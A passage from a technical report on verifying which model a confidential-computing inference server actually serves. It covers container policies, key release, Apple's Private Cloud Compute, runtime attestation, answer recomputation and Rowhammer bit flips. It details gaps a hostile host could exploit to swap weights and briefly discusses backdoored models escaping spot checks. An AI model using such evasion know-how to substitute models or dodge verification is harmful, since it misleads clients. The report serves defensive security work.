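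This comparison resembles RATA's record of the last change, except that RATA's hardware detects every write, while the register depends on software to report each load. The comparison works best if the operator reserves one register for models. Otherwise, unrelated events will keep changing the value. The IMA documentation estimates that a log can grow from about 5,000 entries at boot to 100,000 over time. The client can save the last value it verified and replay only the new entries, but it would still have to examine each one.

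If the second report reveals an unapproved adapter, the client can discard the answer but cannot take back the prompt, which the adapter may already have sent elsewhere, as the adapter in Red Hat's test did.

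## Limiting what the machine may load through policies and key release

A client can learn about an unapproved adapter from a measurement log only after the server has loaded it. To act before the load, operators can use a policy inside the confidential VM to block files that its owner did not list, and a key service to withhold the key to encrypted weights from machines that fail attestation. Vendors often combine these methods, but key release does not keep the served model fixed.

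### How a confidential container gets its policy

Many operators run inference servers under Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Whoever controls Kubernetes can normally start any container, change its settings or open a shell inside it. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs the containers inside a confidential VM. Inside the VM, a program called the Kata agent starts and stops them at the host's request. The agent checks each request against a policy because the host is untrusted.

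Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference, explain that the VM image is generic while each workload needs its own policy. The launch measurement is therefore the same whatever the policy, and the policy's hash goes into a separate field of the attestation report. AMD calls this field HOST_DATA and Intel calls it MR_CONFIG_ID. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* and Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, which describes a product built on the same agent, set out the process:

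1. On a computer that the owner trusts, a tool reads the deployment files and writes a policy. The policy lists the digest of each container image and the command, arguments and environment variables that each container may use.
2. The owner puts the policy into a document called Init-Data, together with settings such as the address of the key service.
3. The host launches the VM and writes the hash of that document into the report field, where it stays fixed.
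4. Software inside the VM hashes the document it received and compares the result with the field. If they differ, the containers do not start.
5. The Kata agent checks every later request against the policy. It downloads an image only if the digest matches.

The untrusted host can write the policy's hash because it gains nothing by lying. If it supplies a harmful policy with the approved policy's hash, the VM detects the mismatch. If it supplies the harmful policy's own hash instead, the VM starts, but the signed report contains that hash rather than the approved one.

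A client catches the second trick only if it checks the policy field. Imamura lists three comparisons for the verifier: the launch measurement with its reference value, the policy field with the hash of the expected policy, and the image digest inside the policy with the expected image. A client that makes only the first comparison knows that the VM enforces some policy, but that policy might permit everything.

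On machines that use a virtual TPM, software inside the VM instead adds the hash to a register, PCR 8, after launch, so the client also relies on that software to record the right document.

### Operations the policy has to block

A policy that lists the correct image can still leave the host several ways to change the model:

| What the host might request | How it could change the model |
|---|---|
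| Open a shell or run another program in the container | The program could replace the weights or restart the server |
| Copy a file into the container | The file could be another model or an adapter |
| Start a container from an unlisted image | The image could contain a different server or model |
| Attach another disk or folder | Different weights could appear at the path the server reads |
| Change the server's command or environment variables | The new settings could name another model or enable weight updates |
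| Send input to a running program | The program might accept it as a command |
| Replace the policy | Every other restriction could disappear |

Replacing the policy after launch recreates the TOCTOU gap, because the hash in the attestation report still describes the policy at launch. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* records that the company relabeled its default policy "permissive" and changed its recommended example so that it blocks replacing the policy, running extra programs and reading a container's output. Red Hat later completed work on a policy that is "secure by default" for all its Confidential Containers deployments.

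A policy rule can easily be too loose. The sample policy in the Confidential Containers documentation, for example, permits a new container if at least one of the storage sources in the request is the approved image. It does not restrict the other storage sources, the command or the environment variables, so a host could attach a second source with different weights and still satisfy the rule. The sample is only an illustration, and the project recommends generating policies with a tool and then reviewing them.

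Generated policies have gaps too. Edgeless Systems lists three in its own product, each of which could matter for a model:

- **Extra volumes have no integrity check.** A volume is a disk or folder attached to a container. If the weights are on one, the host can replace them without violating the policy. The server needs its own digest check or a disk protected by dm-verity.
- **The host can leave out a container or change the starting order.** Suppose one container checks the weights and another runs the server. The host could start only the server. Putting the check and the server in one container avoids this.
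- **The host can omit environment variables.** Omitting vLLM's development flag is harmless, but omitting SGLang-Omni's administrator key would open its administrative calls.

NVIDIA similarly warns that in its design for Confidential Containers, the host can manipulate attached storage, and that environment variables from Kubernetes remain untrusted unless the key service supplies them as sealed secrets.

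The policy can also reveal secrets, because anyone with permission to view the deployment in Kubernetes can read it. If an operator passes SGLang's administrator key through an environment variable, the generated policy may contain that key.

The policy governs requests from the host to the Kata agent. When a trainer sends new weights to vLLM over the network, the request goes to the inference server and bypasses the agent. The policy can still prevent such updates indirectly by fixing the server's command and settings.

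### How key release works

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, treats attestation as passive protection until other systems act on it. In the second level of its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the systems that supply keys and sensitive data check a VM's attestation evidence before releasing anything.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architectures apply this to model weights. They are for developers who want to run a proprietary model in a customer's data center without revealing it to the customer. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the weights stay encrypted outside the confidential VM, whether they are kept as encrypted files in the VM image, on encrypted storage, or on a server from which the VM fetches them after boot. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* gives the same three options for Kubernetes.

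Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the VM gets the key:

1. The key service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The VM opens a secure connection to the service.
3. The VM sends an attestation report that includes a newly generated public key.
4. The service verifies the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key, and returns it.

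NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes several parties responsible for limiting what the machine may load. The model provider decides which measurements are acceptable. A key-release authority keeps the reference values and enforces the decision. The company that runs the hardware can switch the machine off but never receives the key.

This arrangement protects the model's owner, but the end user needs a separate check. A server that has received its key has met the owner's conditions, which may differ from the client's. For example, the key service might approve ten versions of the VM when a client trusts only one.

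### Secret weights and a fixed model

Call the proprietary model W. Key release is meant to guarantee the first of these statements, while a client who wants to know which model is answering needs the second:

VM can read W ⇒ VM is approved

VM is approved ⇒ VM answers only with W

Suppose a developer installs the encrypted weights W in a bank's data center, and a bank employee copies the file to an ordinary server and requests the key. That server can't produce an acceptable attestation report, so the key service doesn't release the key and the employee can't read the weights.

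The employee then uses the approved VM, which has already received the key and loaded W. Its policy allows an extra folder, and its inference server can load any compatible model from there. The employee puts a public model, W′, in the folder and tells the server to switch. W′ isn't encrypted, so the server loads it without requesting a key from the key service. The service's records show one correct release to an approved machine, and a new attestation report has the same launch measurement and policy hash as before. Clients now receive answers from W′, although W is still secret.

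Tinfoil's Gemma example shows the opposite combination: anyone can download the weights, but the measured configuration is designed to keep the model fixed.

Encryption can help restrict which model is loaded if the measured loader accepts only files it can decrypt with the released key. The cipher has to be authenticated, meaning that decryption fails if anyone without the key has created or altered the file. The widely used AES-GCM has this property. The bank's employee could then no longer load W′, because the loader would reject an unencrypted file.

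Whoever holds the model's encryption key can encrypt a different model with it, so a client who distrusts the model provider gains little from key release. NVIDIA likewise says that its design does not protect against a malicious VM image from the model provider.

The same key may also decrypt several models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against reusing a key widely, because one leak would expose more data and very large files can exceed a cipher's safe limits. Reuse also makes successful decryption weaker evidence of which model was loaded. If January's weights and February's retrained weights are encrypted with the same key, the host can supply either file and decryption will succeed.

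The third weakness is that the host might direct the VM to a key service that the host controls, which would supply a key for a model the host encrypted. Confidential Containers addresses this by putting the key service's address in the Init-Data document, whose hash is in the attestation report. The VM also has to authenticate the service at that address. The project's sample configuration uses plain HTTP and no certificate, so a real deployment would need a stricter one.

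A weight digest in the measured files avoids all three problems, because it identifies one set of weights regardless of who encrypted them. The loader still has to build the model from the bytes it checked, and the server must not accept replacement weights later.

### A generic loader and its key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their paper as a set of design principles, and it does not document a service that Anthropic runs. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. Their central component is a loader inside the protected environment that decrypts the weights, loads the model and runs it. They require the following:

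- The loader works with any model and contains no secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them.
- It uses the weights and prompts only as inference requires and does not leak them.
- All parties can audit its source code.
- The parties can confirm that the program matches the source, either by rebuilding it and getting an identical result, by analyzing the finished program, or by relying on a version that a third party has already checked.
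- The host checks that it has launched the genuine loader, and the key service never releases keys to a loader in debugging mode.

A generic loader is convenient for the model's owner because the same program can serve many models and rarely needs to change. For the same reason, a client cannot tell from the loader's measurement which model has been loaded. The paper treats user verification of the software that handles their data as optional, and even then the aim is to confirm that it is a genuine inference system that keeps their data contained. The requirements do not oblige the loader to report a weight digest.

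Adding a digest of the weights would not break the rule against secrets, because the digest does not reveal the weights. An operator could keep the loader generic by putting the digest in a separate measured policy, as Confidential Containers does with image digests.

The location of the key service determines who could bypass its checks:

| Location | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | It may support attestation already | Someone who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
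| A machine that the model's owner controls | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The owner has to build a secure service that verifies reports correctly |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to preserve across restarts |

For the most dangerous models, the paper follows a RAND report on securing weights and keeps the key inside the protected environment.

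The key service checks a VM when the VM requests the key. Removing the VM from the approved list later prevents new releases but does not remove weights from a VM that already has them, so the operator also has to shut that VM down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn of a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. If an operator retires a flawed loader but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

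### When Apple's servers close the list

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI models that are too large for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server can run only the programs on a list called a trust cache, which Apple signs and approves for that server. The Secure Enclave, a security processor, loads the list so that no one can change it while the server is running. The server also cannot generate new executable code in memory.

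In Apple's system, a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in a public log. The set of programs a server may load is therefore fixed before it can read any user data. The servers have no remote shell, and one of Apple's basic requirements is that staff cannot expand their access by loading more software.

Weights are data, so a fixed list of programs does not by itself limit which weights those programs load. Apple protects models with the mechanism used for the Mac's Signed System Volume, which checks system files against a signed hash, much as dm-verity does. This should prevent an outsider from substituting a model Apple has not approved. Apple's overview does not say whether the set of approved models is also fixed before the first request.

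Apple's security guide has an appendix on the services whose configuration can change at runtime, according to the table of contents that ConductAtlas reproduces. Before concluding that the model is fixed, a researcher would have to show that none of those settings can select different weights.

Researchers can inspect the programs Apple publishes, but *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple releases only part of the source code and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs to compare them. The published source code contains a signature check on one kind of access token, but when the researchers overwrote the signatures with zeros, Apple's servers still accepted the tokens. The check appeared to be switched off. It controls access to the service rather than the choice of model, but the finding shows why a client needs evidence about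 settings as well as code.

A closed list can also contain more than one acceptable entry. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the client's test as

A(B) = valid attestation of m(B) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

where B is the server's software, m(B) is its measurement and L is the log of authorized releases. They built a small imitation of Apple's system with two authorized programs. Both passed the test and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept enough information to reconstruct a 64 × 64 pixel version of each photograph almost exactly. The experiment does not suggest that Apple does this. As with WhatsApp's log, a client that checks only for membership treats all authorized releases alike, even if they contain different models. It could tell them apart by recording their measurements.

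In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple kept the ban on privileged access and said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. The trust cache is part of Apple's own hardware and operating system, and the announcement does not specify what restricts the software that Google's machines can load.

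### What strict policies cost

Under a strict policy, even small changes require a new release. Microsoft's *Confidential containers overview* tells customers not to use the "latest" label for an image, because the policy contains measurements of one exact image. After deployment, customers also cannot change environment variables that come from Kubernetes settings. They must explicitly enable log streaming and extra commands.

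Changing even one vLLM option produces a new policy hash. The key service and the clients both have to approve it, and the operator has to restart the VM. NVIDIA requires someone to record and approve new measurements before the production keys become available again. If the operator replaces servers gradually, everyone has to accept both versions for a while, then remember to stop accepting the old one.

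Key release can delay any restart. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This gives a thief fewer opportunities, but a crashed server can't reload its model until the key service is back online.

Emergencies are the hardest case. Operators often keep a "break-glass" route, which gives privileged access for serious faults. NVIDIA disables interactive logins and says any such route needs separate approval, but it does not say that clients must be told. If engineers have to start a VM with a different image or policy to use the route, the attestation report changes and clients can refuse to connect. But if the approved policy already permits a shell, the report is the same whether or not anyone has opened one.

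An operator who wants clients to rely on a fixed model has to exclude emergency access or publish the policy that permits it. Apple excludes it and lets its engineers see only logs and metrics that it specified and reviewed in advance. They may therefore have to release new software before they can diagnose a fault nobody anticipated.

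## Checking the model while it answers

A policy can keep unlisted files out of a confidential VM, but someone may still change the model after it has loaded, by a route the policy does not cover. Researchers have proposed checking for such changes while the server is running by hashing everything that enters the program, testing a few layers of the model at intervals, signing each answer, or recomputing a sample of the answers on another machine. None of these methods examines all the weights in GPU memory as the model produces an answer, so each misses some changes.

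### Hashing every input

An attack on a program's memory usually begins with an input the user did not expect. External-Input Attestation therefore records every input before the protected program can use it. Huang, Kao and colleagues presented this method in *EXIA* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

They treat the program as a machine that starts in a known state, which the launch measurement identifies. From there, it changes state only by running its own code or by receiving something from outside. A client who knows the starting state and every later input can then be confident that no attacker has steered the program somewhere else. The evidence is a running hash, the External-Input Measurement (EIM):

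EIMᵢ = H(EIMᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th input, H is a hash function and EIM₀ is a fixed starting value. As with a runtime register, omitting, adding or reordering inputs changes the result. The service returns the EIM with its answer, and the client compares it with a value calculated from the inputs it sent.

A measurement log depends on the server or the kernel to report each load. In EXIA, a separate recorder sits between the program and everything outside it. The AMD version puts this recorder at the VM's highest privilege level, above the operating system:

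1. The host passes an input to the recorder.
2. The recorder copies the input into memory that the operating system cannot access, hashes the copy and updates the EIM.
3. The recorder sets a flag to show that the input is new.
4. The program checks the flag, reads the input, and clears both.

Copying before hashing prevents the kind of swap that defeated the path loader in the TDX study. The order also puts the first malicious input in the record before it can do any harm, so an attacker who uses that input to take over the program still cannot remove it from the hash.

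On an inference server built this way, weight files, adapters and transfers from a trainer would all count as inputs, so the EIM would reveal a later load even if nobody had added logging to the server.

The verifier has to know all the inputs, so Huang and colleagues limit the design to programs that use public data, programs with a single user, and groups of users who are willing to share their inputs. A commercial inference server fits none of these cases, because a customer would need every other customer's prompts to reproduce the EIM. The AMD version hashes each input before adding it to the chain, so customers could in principle exchange hashes instead. But they could not tell from a hash whether another customer's input was a normal prompt or an attack.

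The researchers measured how much time the method adds:

| Task | Platform | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters | RISC-V, in an emulator | 0.47% |
| Training LeNet-5, a small image classifier | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.80–5.89% |
| Inference with AlexNet, a larger image classifier | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.53–2.58% |
| Inference with LeNet-5 | AMD SEV-SNP | 1.15–18.30% |

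The overhead was highest when LeNet-5 processed few images at a time and fell to about 1.2% with 128. Hashing adds relatively little time when a program does a lot of computation on each byte it receives, as in training, but loading weights involves a lot of data and little computation. The AMD recorder needed 1.51 milliseconds to hash 4 KB. At that rate, a 35 MB adapter would take about 13 seconds and a 140 GB model more than 14 hours. Huang and colleagues identify hashing as the bottleneck and suggest running it in parallel or on special hardware. They also mention hashing only a random sample of the inputs, which would be faster but could miss a malicious one.

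EXIA never inspects the weights. If an expected input triggers a bug that corrupts them, the EIM still matches. The researchers class this as a reliability problem, and they also exclude physical attacks.

### Sampling layers for a watermark

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests the model directly, but only a few layers at a time. The system is for companies that sell devices with a built-in language model and want to prevent resellers from replacing the model. The device's protected memory is too small for the whole model, so the model runs in ordinary memory and a small protected program checks it.

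Before selling the device, the company slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that the layer's response to secret test inputs encodes a pattern of bits, called a watermark. The watermark averages 20 bits per layer. While the device is in use, the protected program chooses some layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs test inputs through them and decodes the bits. By default, it does this every 100 tokens, and a single wrong bit stops the model.

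An altered model goes undetected if every round happens to choose only unaltered layers. The probability of this is

P(evasion) = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where L is the number of layers, t the number altered, k the number sampled in each round and r the number of rounds. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose someone alters one of 32 layers and each round samples four. A round misses the altered layer with probability 28/32 = 0.875. Over 20 independent rounds, the probability falls to 0.875²⁰, or about 0.07. At the default interval, however, 20 rounds take 2,000 tokens, which is longer than many answers:

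| Layers altered, out of 32 | Evasion after 100 tokens | After 300 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one layer of the model had been altered, the device would have only a one-in-three chance of detecting the change by the end of a 300-token answer.

The formula also assumes that sampling an altered layer always reveals the change. When the researchers tested this by fine-tuning every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, every layer failed the check, but 84.84% of the watermark bits still matched. If each bit matched independently with that probability, a layer with 20 bits would pass about 4% of the time (0.8484²⁰ ≈ 0.04).

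A smaller change, such as one altered weight, might leave all 20 bits intact. More rounds would then help little, since the same layer would probably pass every time the program chose it. The rounds would no longer be independent chances to catch the change, and the 0.07 in the example would be far too optimistic.

AttestLLM's second defense resembles RATA's last-modified record. A hypervisor monitors the memory pages that hold the model and stops the model if anything modifies them. The design relies on this monitor to detect added LoRA adapters and to stop an attacker from keeping the genuine model in memory just to pass the tests. But the monitor depends on the operating system to identify the right pages, and Zhang and colleagues assume the operating system is trustworthy. A client who distrusts the administrator of a confidential VM could not make that assumption.

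AttestLLM's sampling checks made each token take 8–9% longer on average. Running the whole model inside protected memory, one piece at a time, increased the time per token by 473% for models with 4-bit weights and 626% for those with 8-bit weights. Sampling is practical on a small device. To use it on a server, an operator would also have to send the results to remote clients, because AttestLLM reports only to the device itself.

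### Signing each answer

A signed answer gives a remote client evidence about its own request. Each signed statement in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, from September 2026, includes an earlier signature for the weights:

σ_model = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

σ_answer = Sign(H(π, σ_input, σ_model, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt and σ_input is a similar signature for the client's input. If anyone changes the answer after the system signs it, the second signature no longer verifies.

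The system reuses σ_model from startup because hashing the weights is slow. It took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ministral-8B takes about 1.9 seconds to answer a question, so hashing its weights for every answer would take about 30 times as long as answering. Hashing them once an hour would use less than 2% of the server's time, but an intruder could then replace the weights just after one check and restore the originals before the next, like the self-erasing malware on microcontrollers.

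The system treats inputs more strictly than weights. It hashes the copy of an input that is already in protected memory, and it checks data too large to keep there each time the data is used. It will therefore detect any change someone makes to an input after the system has committed to it.

The digest of the weights computed at startup misses later transfers, adapters loaded on request and an intruder's changes to GPU memory. The server's code could recalculate the digest after each update it makes, but a change it doesn't detect would not trigger a recalculation.

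A second shortcut is for the system to create its own signing key in the VM's memory and have the hardware attest to that key once, instead of requesting a hardware signature for each answer. For questions about a private document, this reduces the added running time from 0.07–0.13% to 0.003–0.005%. The saving is tiny, and the shortcut brings back the weakness that researchers exploited in DICE devices. An intruder who copies the key from memory could use it on another machine to sign answers from another model.

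A signed answer is useful evidence even if its digest is outdated, because it commits the service to a particular model, prompt and output. If an auditor later finds that the named model would not have produced that output, the operator cannot plausibly deny having sent it.

### Recomputing answers on another machine

Finding out what the named model would have produced requires running it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate verification server that recomputes the production servers' answers. The paper mainly addresses intruders who smuggle out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, but the same check can also detect a different model. The verification server has its own hardware and software and does not have to respond quickly, so it could hash its weights before each batch of checks. This would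 be too slow on a server with customers waiting.

Running the same prompt on a separate copy of the model and comparing the two answers does not work as a test. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. The order can depend on the GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, with settings that always choose the most likely token. None of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

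Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method called Token-DiFR that tolerates these small differences. It relies on the fact that the randomness in a model's answers comes from a seed, a number that determines all the random choices:

1. The server and the verifier agree on a seed.
2. For each new token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The server adds random noise generated from the seed and chooses the candidate with the highest total.
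3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating them.
4. At each position, the verifier generates the same noise and works out which token it would have chosen.

It then calculates how far the server's token falls short:

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[s] + T·g[s])

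Here v is the verifier's choice, s is the server's choice, ℓ is the logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Suppose there are three candidates and T is 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | δ if the server chose this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| no | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| maybe | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The verifier expects "no". A rounding difference might occasionally change a close decision, but it is very unlikely to produce "maybe". The verifier caps δ, averages it over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from servers known to be honest.

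Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, which is consistent with the failure to match whole answers. If each token matches with probability 0.98, a 200-token answer has only about a 2% chance of matching throughout, and the two texts may diverge after the first difference. Token-DiFR avoids this divergence by feeding the server's own text to the verifier, so that one mismatch does not affect the comparison at later positions.

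### How small a change the method detects

The researchers tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted a detector as successful only if it caught faulty servers while raising a false alarm on no more than 1% of honest batches. Under that limit, 300 tokens were enough to detect weights reduced to 4 bits almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Smaller changes needed more text, and some escaped when the honest servers used a mixture of GPUs:

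| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | Detected in 100–500 tokens | Detected in a few thousand tokens |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | Detected in 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Detected in a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |
| A bug that picks one of the top two tokens at random, 1% of the time | Detected | Not reliably detected |

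When the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the server, it could detect even the smallest changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B within a few thousand tokens. Combining the scores differently also helped. A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for routine monitoring, because an auditor who checked 1,000 honest batches a day could expect up to ten false alarms and would need a second test to follow them up.

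The tests covered quantization, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs, which a careless or cost-cutting provider might introduce. A model with a backdoor is harder to detect because it may behave almost normally until a trigger appears. Spot checks work well when a change affects every answer, but they can easily miss one that affects only a few. Suppose a server gives 10,000 answers, a backdoor affects ten of them, and an auditor recomputes a random 1%. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

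The method also needs three things that a client may not have:

- **The weights.** Clients can check open-weight models themselves. For a private model, they have to rely on the developer or an auditor with access.
- **The seed.** At a temperature of zero, the model uses no random noise, so a client needs no seed. But a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.
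- **The prompt.** Clients have their own prompts, but a separate verification server would have to read them too. To preserve confidentiality, it would need to be another confidential VM that clients can check.

Attestation can help with the second problem. If the launch evidence covers the server's code and settings, a client can check that the server does not choose a model based on the temperature.

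A related method, Activation-DiFR, also compares the model's internal calculations. The server sends a compressed sample of them with each answer, and the verifier needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a server could write the text another way, then run the correct model over it to produce matching calculations. This costs as much as using the correct model, so it wouldn't help a provider trying to save money, but the expense wouldn't deter an attacker who wants to control the answers.

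### Testing the text alone

Without the weights or the seed, a client can only look for statistical differences in the text. Cai and colleagues tried the main methods and found that small changes usually escaped them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to distinguish a model's text from that of its 8-bit version | 49–52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | It often names its family and developer, but seldom gives its size or precision correctly |
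| Compare its scores on standard benchmarks | Almost no difference; Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version 77.8% |
| Compare the statistical distribution of many answers | Usually failed on smaller models; on larger ones, failed when only 20% of answers came from the 8-bit version |

In the last case, the test flagged the dishonest provider about 5% of the time. It was set to flag honest providers at the same rate, so a positive result was no evidence of dishonesty.

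Larger substitutions are easier to detect. Earlier researchers used the same kind of classifier to tell apart models from different companies with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models in one family with about 80%. Text tests can give a client some protection against a crude replacement, but a provider can weaken them by mixing in answers from the real model or by recognizing test prompts.

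Some services also report the probability of each token they generate. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities much more informative than the text, though few providers give enough detail and the client needs a reference copy of the model. An average of these probabilities is easy to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's. A detector based on that average then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

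Cai and colleagues conclude that confidential hardware offers the most robust protection because it guarantees which code and weights are running. The hardware guarantees the weights only if measured software identifies them and nothing changes them afterward. Recomputing answers can supply some of the missing evidence because it tests the model's behavior after the weights have loaded.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

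The weights can also change without anyone loading or writing a file. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in tightly packed rows. If a program reads one row over and over, charge can leak into neighboring rows and flip bits there, even though the program has no permission to write to them. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains this technique, which is called Rowhammer.

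Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to carry out a Rowhammer attack on a GPU's memory. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attacker's program and the victim's took turns on the same GPU. A single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of the victim's neural network from 80% to 0.1%.

One bit can do so much damage because some bits in FP16, a common 16-bit number format, record a number's size as a power of two. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value can overwhelm everything else the layer calculates.

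The usual defense is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. It stopped the 2025 attack but slowed the GPU by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC disabled by default.

*GPUThor* (2026) describes a stronger attack. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, the attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, compared with at most hundreds in the earlier GPU attacks. With ECC on, it caused far fewer errors, but two of them involved three bits at once, and the GPU "corrected" these to the wrong value. Crashes were more common. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack forced the GPU to reset about every two hours.

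These experiments show that an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy or stop the GPU. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could use Rowhammer to give a large language model a chosen new behavior, which would require flipping particular bits. The experiments also used workstation cards, whereas the H100 in WhatsApp's service has a different type of memory, HBM. An attacker would first need to run a program on the same GPU as the model.

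If a flip did occur in a confidential GPU, the methods for checking a running model would differ in whether they could reveal it:

| Method | Would it reveal a flipped bit in the weights? |
|---|---|
| EXIA | No, because the inference server receives no new input |
| Watermarked layers | Only if a round samples the affected layer and the flip changes a watermark bit |
| Signed answers with a digest from startup | No, because the digest stays the same |
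| Recomputed answers | Yes, if the flip noticeably changes the answers that someone recomputes |

A log of loads would have no new entry either. Even a hardware record of the last write, like RATA's, would probably miss the flip, because it tracks write commands and the attacker only reads. Reloading the weights from a verified disk would repair them. But if the operator restarted only the inference server and it reconnected to SGLang's weight cache, it would keep using the damaged copy.
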